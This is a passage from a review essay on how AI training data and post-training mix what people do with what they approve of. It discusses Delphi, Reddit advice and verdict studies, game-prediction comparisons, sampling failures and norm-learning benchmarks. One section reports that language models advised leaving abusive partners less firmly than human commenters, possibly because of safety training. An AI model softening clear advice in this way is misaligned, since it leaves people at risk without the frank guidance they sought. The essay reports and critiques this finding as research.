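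The system also has to combine conflicting statements. In one example, a bus driver and a sign say that passengers may eat on the bus, two friends say not to, and a stranger says that passengers should. The system gives each statement the same weight, so it finds as much support for eating being optional as for it being forbidden. A person would probably trust the driver and the sign about the rules, and the friends about what other passengers will mind.

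Even sentences with explicit markers such as "must" can be misread. As Olson and Forbus note, "must" can describe what a goal requires as well as what people demand. "You must leave by six to catch the train" expresses no norm. Sentences that seem to describe how people usually behave can also express demands. A parent who tells a child "We don't hit people" is forbidding it, probably because the child just did. In an office kitchen, "People always leave their dirty cups in the sink" is a complaint, though it has the form of a descriptive norm.

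Most sentences about behaviour state neither a descriptive nor an injunctive norm. Someone who reads that Karli yelled in the library already knows that libraries are supposed to be quiet, so the writer doesn't need to say so. The writer may convey a judgement through word choice ("she finally turned up") or by describing a reaction ("the librarian glared"), or may not express one. "He came an hour late and didn't even apologise" shows that the writer expected an apology, but not whether most late guests apologise or the writer merely thinks they should.

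### Delphi and its Norm Bank

Researchers can pay people to add the judgements that unmarked sentences lack. Jiang and colleagues did this on a large scale for Delphi, the model of moral judgements discussed earlier. They combined existing datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations. For one of these datasets, Social Chemistry 101, crowd workers wrote rules of thumb about situations taken from Reddit forums, an advice column and short stories.

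Jiang and colleagues then trained a language model, Delphi, to predict the judgement from the description. Delphi's judgements depended on context. For example, it accepted killing a bear to save a child but not to please a child. On entries it had not seen in training, it gave the right judgement 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a 2020 language model without this training. Because the test entries also came from the Norm Bank, the score measures agreement with the same pool of annotators, and Delphi might agree less with people elsewhere.

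Delphi learned injunctive norms, or more exactly what its annotators said they approved of. But paying people to judge situations does not remove reporting bias from the choice of situations. If crowd workers judge situations taken from forums, the dataset will contain many more family quarrels than uneventful dinners.

### Advice from a forum and from models

People on advice forums give judgements without being paid. On r/relationship_advice, a Reddit community, users describe problems with their partners and others tell them what to do. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared this advice with that of four small, low-cost language models on 11,565 posts. The human advice was each post's highest-voted comment, if it was long enough and had a score of at least five. The models received only the text of the post, with no instructions.

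One of the measures was a leave ratio. It divides the number of words and phrases such as "leave" and "break up" by the total number of those and of words such as "stay" and "communicate". Van Nuenen also calculated it for 153 posts with strong agreement, where at least 70% of the eligible comments leaned towards leaving:

| Source of advice | All posts | Posts with strong agreement |
|---|---|---|
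| Top human comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The models used terms such as "red flag" and "gaslighting" about as often as the commenters did, but they were less likely to tell the poster to leave. When one poster described a partner who tracked her location and restricted her friendships, the top comment began "This is textbook abuse. Leave." A model instead suggested talking openly with him about how his behaviour made her feel.

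Van Nuenen argues that the models limit how firmly they advise, however clear the case, citing a gap that is widest where the community agrees most. The table only partly supports this. Every model's ratio rose on the posts with strong agreement, staying at roughly the same fraction of the human figure. The human figure was also bound to rise, because these were the posts where commenters used the language of leaving.

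In the 891 posts that all four models classified as involving harm, the leave ratio was 0.64 for the community and 0.39 for the models, so failure to notice the harm cannot explain the difference. Counting words is crude, since "don't stay" counts towards staying. But when two people compared 50 pairs of responses, both saw a clear difference in 20 pairs, and they agreed in all 20 on which response leaned more towards leaving.

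Part of the gap comes from the models' default style. In a test on 500 posts, van Nuenen asked the models to answer as a commenter on the forum would, and the gap in recommendations to leave shrank by 38%. Safety training may be one cause of that default, and comparing base and post-trained models can examine this more directly.

The comments mainly express an injunctive norm that the poster's partner should not track her location. "Leave" is advice about the poster's interests, and someone can give it without disapproving of people who stay. The comments also don't show what people in her position do. Many may stay for years, for reasons such as money or children, and the study did not record what the posters did next.

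### Verdicts on everyday dilemmas

People ask for verdicts more directly on another Reddit forum, r/AmITheAsshole. They describe something they did, and commenters judge whether they were in the wrong. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) used the forum to build the Moral Dilemma Dataset, which contains 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgements, each with a written reason.

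The researchers started with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. Because models may have seen such posts in training and may tend to side with the narrator, they had a language model rewrite each one without the forum's typical framing. They kept only the 7.2% that the model did not identify as coming from the forum in any of three attempts. In a check, people who read the rewritten versions understood the main facts much as people who read the originals did.

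For each dilemma, Russo and colleagues asked ten models for as many judgements as people had given, then compared the models' share of "acceptable" verdicts with the people's share. The average difference was 0.25 for the GPT models, 0.28 for the Claude models and 0.22 for a "council" that pooled the answers of several models.

The models matched people well when at least 90% of the human judgements agreed. When people were almost evenly divided, the difference rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the council. If people split exactly 50 to 50, a difference of 0.34 means the models split about 84 to 16. With only about 32 judgements per dilemma on each side, chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.1. The models therefore tended to show a clear majority where the community was divided.

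The models' reasons were also less varied than people's. The ten values that the models mentioned most, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values in their explanations, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Russo and colleagues then gave models values to reason from, sampled according to what people mention for each topic. This improved the match with people by 64.3%, so the models could produce more varied judgements than they gave by default.

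In the two Reddit studies, Russo and colleagues found that models were closest to people on clear dilemmas, while van Nuenen found that they were furthest from people on clear relationship problems. The results may differ because Russo and colleagues asked who was in the wrong, while van Nuenen measured what the adviser told someone to do. A model can agree that a husband is controlling and still recommend counselling. The studies also used different forums, models and measures, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

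### Whose norms a forum's verdicts express

A forum's verdicts are a selective record of its injunctive norms. People post when they are upset or unsure, and they tell only their own side. A host whose guest came ten minutes late has no reason to consult strangers, so the forum contains few verdicts on minor lateness and many on extreme cases. A designer who wanted Jackson's whole curve of approval, from arriving early to arriving two hours late, would have to guess most of it.

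Commenters are also a small group who enjoy judging strangers' quarrels. On r/relationship_advice, voters reward certainty, so ambivalent comments are unlikely to reach the top. Van Nuenen found that controlling behaviour was the subject of 28% of the posts with strong agreement but only 8% of all posts, and suggests that the community is most certain about stories that fit a familiar pattern, which are not always the most serious cases.

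The researchers' choices narrow the data further. Russo and colleagues had good reasons to discard posts that a model recognised, but the remaining dilemmas may differ from the forum's usual ones. Such a dataset can show what these commenters condemn in the cases they see, but not how a whole country would judge the same cases or how often such cases happen.

### What filtering and re-weighting can do

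A developer can make a corpus favour descriptive or injunctive norms by filtering texts or giving some more weight than others. Selecting by genre works best for injunctive norms. Etiquette guides, codes of conduct and forum verdicts mostly contain norms of this kind, though these are the norms of the people who write them. No genre is as good a source for what people actually do. Diaries probably come closest, but people leave ordinary behaviour out of them too.

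Selecting particular sentences can recover some of what is missing because, as Gordon and Van Durme point out, people often reveal ordinary facts in passing. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that they normally sleep every day. A year earlier, in *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies*, Gordon and Schubert used simple patterns to estimate roughly how often people do things such as eat a sandwich or get married. These methods give broad categories of frequency, not precise rates. Some bias also remains, since Gordon and Van Durme note that even among passing references, a "plane that crashed" is far more common than a "plane that landed".

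Re-weighting can correct the counts if the developer knows how large the bias is. In the dinner example, people are 20 times as likely to write about a late arrival as about a punctual one. Counting each mention of punctuality 20 times gives 160 mentions against 40, which restores the true rate of 20% late. But the developer can find the factor of 20 only by counting real arrivals, and that count already gives the conduct-based reference. A factor that is right for lateness may be wrong for unpaid debts, which people find more embarrassing to write about, and re-weighting cannot recover acts that nobody mentioned.

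Removing texts that mention a bad act can also remove disapproval of it. If a developer deletes every text that mentions bullying, the training data contains fewer accounts of bullying but also fewer objections to it. Keeping only the texts about bullying that condemn it preserves the injunctive norm, but makes the corpus even less useful for estimating how common bullying is.

Both methods also operate on whole texts or sentences, but conduct and approval often appear in the same text or sentence. "He came an hour late and nobody minded" reports what a guest did and how the others judged it. To separate the two, researchers have to record them as different facts, as Olson and Forbus do in their system, or ask people for whichever one the text leaves out.

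## Tests on language models

A base model learns from text that both reports what people do and expresses approval. Post-training then rewards the answers that raters prefer, so it could shift the model's answers from what people do towards what they approve of. Comparing the base and post-trained versions of the same model is the most direct way to look for this shift.

### Predicting people's moves in games

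Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs, each made up of a base model and a post-trained model from the same organisation. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people made in four kinds of repeated game:

- **Bargaining** (1,788 decisions). Two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, which loses value with each round.
- **Persuasion** (3,180). In each of 20 rounds, a seller describes a product of high or low quality and a buyer decides whether to buy it.
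- **Negotiation** (1,182). A seller and a buyer, each with a private valuation, exchange price offers for a single item.
- **Matrix games** (3,900). Two players each choose between two options for ten rounds, and the payoffs depend on both choices. One of these games was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate.

For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the history of the game so far. They then read off the probability that the model assigned to each possible choice, such as "accept" or "reject", without having it write anything. They correlated these probabilities with what people did, and counted which model in each pair had the higher correlation:

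| Game | Base model ahead | Post-trained model ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| Total | 213 | 22 |

The 120 pairs and four kinds of game allowed 480 possible comparisons. Shapira and colleagues left out a pair if either model gave less than 80% of its probability to the available choices, or if neither model's predictions correlated with people's decisions at 0.3 or more. Base models still did better when the researchers varied these thresholds.

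The format of the prompt does not explain the result. Post-trained models normally receive a prompt laid out as a conversation, while base models receive plain text. When both got plain text, base models still won about five comparisons for every one they lost, and the ratio was similar when both got the conversational layout. The wording also made little difference. In bargaining and negotiation, the researchers tried ten versions of the prompt, including ones that told the model to predict what a human would do or to act as a selfish player, and base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. Their advantage also grew with model size.

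However, a correlation measures only how closely a model's probabilities rise and fall with people's choices. A model that always overestimated the chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points would have the same correlation as one with the right percentages. The result therefore shows that base models are better at predicting which offers people will accept, but not that their probabilities match how often people accept them. A designer who wanted to use a base model as a conduct-based reference would have to check that separately.

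### Where post-trained models predict better

The advantage reversed when people made a single decision. Shapira and colleagues used about 93,000 decisions from 2,416 matrix games that people played only once. Post-trained models predicted the choices better in 57 of 71 pairs, and were ahead in all 12 types of game. They also predicted better in 62 of 90 comparisons on 1,001 choices between two lotteries, such as a 60% chance of \$10 (and otherwise \$2) against an 80% chance of \$7 (and otherwise \$1).

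The same reversal appeared inside the repeated games. The researchers could compare rounds in three of the four kinds, since the first round of the matrix games offered only two distinct situations. Each cell gives the number of pairs in which the base model was ahead, then the number in which the post-trained model was:

| Game | Round one | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32 to 61 | 82 to 4 |
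| Negotiation | 33 to 39 | 56 to 1 |
| Persuasion | 23 to 30 | 31 to 8 |

The post-trained models' lead in round one is convincing only for bargaining. If the two kinds of model were equally good, leads as large as those in negotiation and persuasion would occur by chance at least one time in five. Many of the pairs also come from the same few model families, so they are not independent evidence. Even so, the change after round one is too large to be due to chance.

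Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training gives models a "normative bias". On their account, raters reward answers that are cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, so the model learns to predict behaviour that people endorse. It therefore predicts people well when they follow normative theory, but badly when they bluff, retaliate or hold grudges.

### Two meanings of "normative"

This account uses "normative" both for what raters approve of and for what game theory prescribes. The evidence from one-shot games concerns the second meaning. Shapira and colleagues calculated each game's Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Post-trained models' predictions correlated with the equilibrium at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for base models. People's choices correlated with it at 0.62, so a model that moved closer to the equilibrium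 would also predict people better.

But people often approve of something other than the equilibrium. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, while most raters would presumably prefer an answer recommending cooperation. A model that had only learned that raters approve of cooperation would move away from the equilibrium in that game. Approval explains even less about the lotteries, where there is nobody to treat fairly or unfairly.

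A simpler explanation for these reversals is that post-training makes models better at giving textbook answers. Shapira and colleagues note that one-shot games are standard examples in training text, and that post-training may reinforce the textbook response. Their data cannot confirm either explanation, because nobody asked people which moves they approve of. Researchers could collect such ratings with the Krupka–Weber task, then check whether post-trained models track the ratings more closely than base models do.

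The results of the repeated games also have an explanation that does not involve norms. If a player has turned down three offers of 40%, she will probably turn down a fourth. A base model, which has learned only to continue text, may be especially good at continuing this pattern. That would explain why its advantage appears as soon as there is a history to continue. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training cannot simply have damaged the models, because damaged models would have done worse everywhere. This is a good argument against general damage, but a model could lose some of its skill at using a history and still improve at one-shot problems. The researchers list the use of history among the possible causes and leave the question open.

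The findings are also limited because all the players faced language models. Nobody told them so in the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, and in the matrix games they knew only that their opponent might be artificial. People may bargain differently with each other, if only because another person would write different messages. All 120 pairs are open-weight models, which anyone can download, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release base versions of their leading models.

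### A first answer between the average and the ideal

Bear and Knobe found that people's idea of a normal amount usually lies between the average and the ideal. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, looked for the same mixture in GPT-4. They asked it for the average amount of something, such as hours of television per day, and separately for the ideal amount. In a third prompt, they asked for the first number that came to mind, and called the answer a sample. Their measure of the shift is

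α = (average − sample) × sign(average − ideal),

where the sign is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below. A positive α means that the sample lies on the ideal side of the average. For television, GPT-4 gave an average of 3.36 hours, an ideal of 1.85 and a sample of 3.25, so α is 0.11. Dividing by the distance between the average and the ideal gives 0.07, which means that the sample covered 7% of that distance. (The paper's text gives 0.92 for this example, which seems to be the remaining distance from the sample to the ideal.)

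Of the 36 concepts for which GPT-4 answered consistently, 24 had a positive α. Sivaprasad and colleagues report a p-value of 0.033, which corresponds to a one-sided test for shifts towards the ideal. A two-sided test would give about 0.065.

A more serious problem is that 25 of the 36 samples lie between 2 and 4, whatever the quantity. GPT-4's first number was 3.7 for calories eaten in a day, 3.35 for the percentage of students who cheat on an exam, and 2.88 for the dollars that people cheat on their taxes. For most of the concepts, the average is above 3 and the ideal is below the average, so a small number counts as a shift towards the ideal. A program that answered "3" to every question would have had a positive α for 26 of the 36 concepts, two more than GPT-4. This experiment therefore provides almost no evidence that GPT-4's answers lean towards the ideal.

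Sivaprasad and colleagues avoided the problem in a second experiment by inventing a hobby called glubbing. They gave GPT-4 the weekly glubbing hours of 100 imaginary people, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 10. In one version of the prompt, glubbing was good for people's health, and more hours earned better grades, on a scale from A+ to D−. In another, it was bad for their health, and more hours earned worse grades. A control version had no grades. For each version, they asked the model 100 times for the first number of hours that came to mind.

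The numbers shifted significantly towards whichever end had the better grades. When the researchers asked for the average instead, GPT-4's answers did not differ significantly from the true one, so it had not misread the data. Because the hours were the same in every version, the shift must come from the values attached to them. This is much better evidence that GPT-4 mixes what is common with what is good. The title of Sivaprasad and colleagues' revised version describes the responses of language models as part descriptive and part prescriptive.

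The cause of the glubbing result is still unclear. The prompt stated that doctors advise people to glub as much as possible, so GPT-4 may have taken the question as a request for a sensible number of hours. People also show a similar mixture, so a model could learn it from their writing without any post-training, and the experiment included no base model to test this.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

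A model may be able to state how common each answer is and still not give answers in those proportions, as Meister and colleagues found with GPT-4. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, traced this gap to post-training.

Researchers told GPT-4o 200 times to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of cases. Raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more varied, could not fix this. For some requests, GPT-4o gave its top answer more than a million times the probability of the next one, and restoring a 70/30 split would have needed a temperature of about 17, while the maximum is 2.

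GPT-4o did give the right percentages when the researchers asked it to describe the distribution, but this is not very informative because the prompt already contained them. A test on 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys is more useful, since the prompts did not include the answers. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question as 100 different people, defined by traits such as age, education and party. The resulting distribution had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from the real one. When GPT-4o instead stated the percentages for the whole population directly, the distance was 0.22.

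The simulated people were unusually predictable. In a smaller test, the researchers asked the same simulated person the same question 50 times, and in 57% of cases the answer never changed. A description such as "a Democrat aged 40 with a degree" fits many people who would not all agree, so a model that gives one answer for all of them loses their disagreements, even though any one of them might also repeat an answer. Varying the question's wording and the order of the options between calls reduced the distance from the real survey by 21%.

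To find out whether post-training was responsible, Jang and colleagues gave base and post-trained models five distributions to sample from. The average distance from the requested distribution was:

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were not good at this either, and failed on the more complicated distributions. But in OLMo-2, whose developers have released each intermediate version, the distance grew at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after training on problems with checkable answers. Further training on ordinary text and code did not have this effect, so the cause appears to be learning to follow instructions and give good answers rather than additional training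 as such.

This loss of variety makes a model give one answer where people give several. At the invented crossing, a post-trained model could correctly state that 70% of pedestrians cross on red and then make the robot cross every time. The loss does not itself favour either kind of norm, because it also affects coin flips, which nobody approves or disapproves of.

In the studies of games, Shapira and colleagues took their predictions from the probabilities that models assign to each choice. In post-trained models, these probabilities are less reliable than the percentages the models state. Post-trained models might have lost fewer comparisons if the researchers had asked them what share of people would accept an offer. The method cannot fully explain the losses, however, because post-trained models won the one-shot comparisons when the same method was used.

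### Learning an unfamiliar norm

In all of these tests, a model relied mostly on what it had learned in training. Gillian Hadfield proposes that a system should instead work out a community's norms after it arrives, largely from what members punish. She co-authored two benchmarks that test whether current models can do this. Both use arbitrary rules so that a model cannot succeed by recalling a familiar custom.

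*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) places a newcomer in a simulated café with six to ten agents in total. The newcomer has a task, such as taking a seat and then leaving, and the community has one of 50 hidden norms. For example, everyone must leave by the left door, move only on even-numbered turns, or queue in a zigzag. An agent that breaks the norm gets a red cross that everyone can see, and loses twice as many points as it would gain by reaching a goal. One of the other agents ignores the norm so that the newcomer can see another agent get the cross.

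The newcomer has 200 turns to work out the norm and writes down its current belief as it goes. The researchers then test it in new episodes in which the shortest route to the goal would break the norm. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer finishes the task without a single violation:

| Newcomer | Same café | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
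| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human participants | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Four smaller open-weight models succeeded in at most 4% of episodes. The human figure overstates typical human performance, because it uses only the best result for each norm. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with and without knowledge of the norm is more useful, because it shows that most of the difficulty is in discovering the norm rather than following it.

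The models learned mainly from their own punishments. Their beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw another agent punished, and hardly at all after they saw others behave acceptably. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, came to believe that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It then saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without punishment, but gave up the belief only when it received a red cross itself. Human participants said they relied mostly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

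Li and colleagues also tried to train the ability. They fine-tuned a small model on some of the norms and tested it on others of the same type. Its success rate rose from zero to 13.7% at best, but it still learned almost nothing from what other agents did.

In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), two agents discuss difficult exam questions with a newcomer, a small model that does better when it can see their reasoning. The community requires every message to include an oddity, such as a lightning symbol or the made-up word "drendal" in place of "and". If the newcomer's message lacks it, the others reply only "No response".

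A newcomer that could only look back on its past discussions rarely learned the norm, even when the researchers used a version of Claude Sonnet. Wynn and colleagues therefore added a second model that studied the community and edited the newcomer's messages before it sent them. The newcomer then followed the norm in 69% of cases when the editor was Gemma 4 31B, and in about 35% when it was Qwen3 8B or GPT-5 Nano. Inserting a symbol or a fixed phrase was much easier than using a word an exact number of times.

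### Habits that nobody enforces

Both studies added habits that members of the community shared but did not enforce. These habits separate descriptive norms from injunctive ones, because breaking them draws no disapproval. A model that learned only from how often people do things would not be expected to distinguish these habits from enforced norms.

Li and colleagues chose eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded every time, then gave all the other agents an extra habit. For some norms, the others always paused after each step, although nobody punished an agent that didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms. Li and colleagues report in the main text that it never mistook the habit for the norm, but they describe a partial exception in the appendix. When the real norm was not to leave by the bottom door, the model inferred rules about queueing and right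 of way from the pauses and missed the rule about the door.

This is a favourable test, because it covers only one model and only norms that model had already mastered. The good result also may not mean that the model recognised the habit as harmless, since a model that learns almost nothing from the acceptable behaviour of others would ignore a harmless habit anyway.

In the discussions, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members habits, such as adding a star or using the word "side". The better the newcomers followed the norm, the more of these habits they picked up, and in many cases they reproduced the habits more often than they followed the norm. One editor correctly identified the lightning symbol as a requirement, but in describing the norm it also listed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as requirements.

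The researchers had asked for some of this copying. They instructed the simplest editor to make each message consistent with the communication patterns in past conversations, which included the habits. Copying a star also has no penalty, so a newcomer who does not know which features matter loses little by including them all. Editors that compared the newcomer's rejected messages with those of the other members still copied habits, but fewer of them, which suggests that they made some use of the sanctions.

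An example shows what a sanction adds to observed conduct. Suppose every message in a community contains both a lightning symbol and a star. Watching the members cannot reveal which one is compulsory. A newcomer who sends three messages can find out:

| Message contains | Result |
|---|---|
| Lightning and star | The others reply |
| Star only | No response |
| Lightning only | The others reply |

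The rejected message shows that the lightning symbol matters, and the last message shows that the star does not. So the absence of a sanction is as informative as a sanction, but only when someone has departed from the usual behaviour. A newcomer who copies everything always gets a reply and never learns that the star is optional. An observer has the same problem in a community where everyone conforms.

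Wynn and colleagues then limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the other members habits that used up many words, such as opening with a sonnet. They cite research that young children copy pointless actions less when copying leaves them worse off. The models' performance on the exam questions and compliance with the norm both fell sharply, by more than half for Gemma 4 31B, the best editor. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying and ran out of words. That is likely, but long sonnets in the transcripts could also have distracted the models from a small symbol. Counting the copied sonnets would provide better evidence than the fall in performance.

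In both benchmarks, the rule never changed, and sanctions were immediate and always correct, unlike many real sanctions. Models that struggle under these conditions would probably have even more trouble learning norms in a real office.

### The reference that post-training leaves

Post-training appears to move a model away from a reference based on what people do. Evidence from repeated games and from sampling supports this, although it comes from open-weight models and partly reflects the use of token probabilities. It is less certain what post-training moves a model towards, because none of these studies compared base and post-trained models with a measure of what a community approves of.

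The result is probably not a full approval-based reference, which would preserve differences of opinion. At the invented crossing, a post-trained model that always waits chooses the most approved action but gives no weight to the 20% of pedestrians who do not disapprove of crossing. In this respect it resembles Christiano's approval-directed agent. Taubenfeld and colleagues found this kind of uniformity in advice, and Russo and colleagues found it in moral verdicts, but neither group compared the models with their base versions.

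The tendencies a model has after post-training are also only defaults. The newcomers in Wynn and colleagues' discussions ran on post-trained models, yet they adopted a community's habits along with its norm once they had seen enough of its messages. A model given many examples of what people do may therefore copy their conduct, including parts that nobody wants.

A better experiment would use situations in which conduct, approval and the textbook answer all differ. A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma is a good candidate, since the textbook answer is to betray, many people cooperate, and even more might say that one should. Researchers would record what people do, ask a separate group what they approve of, and have the base and post-trained versions of several models both choose an action and state percentages. Post-training should move the models towards cooperation if it teaches them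 what people approve of, and towards betrayal if it teaches them textbook answers.
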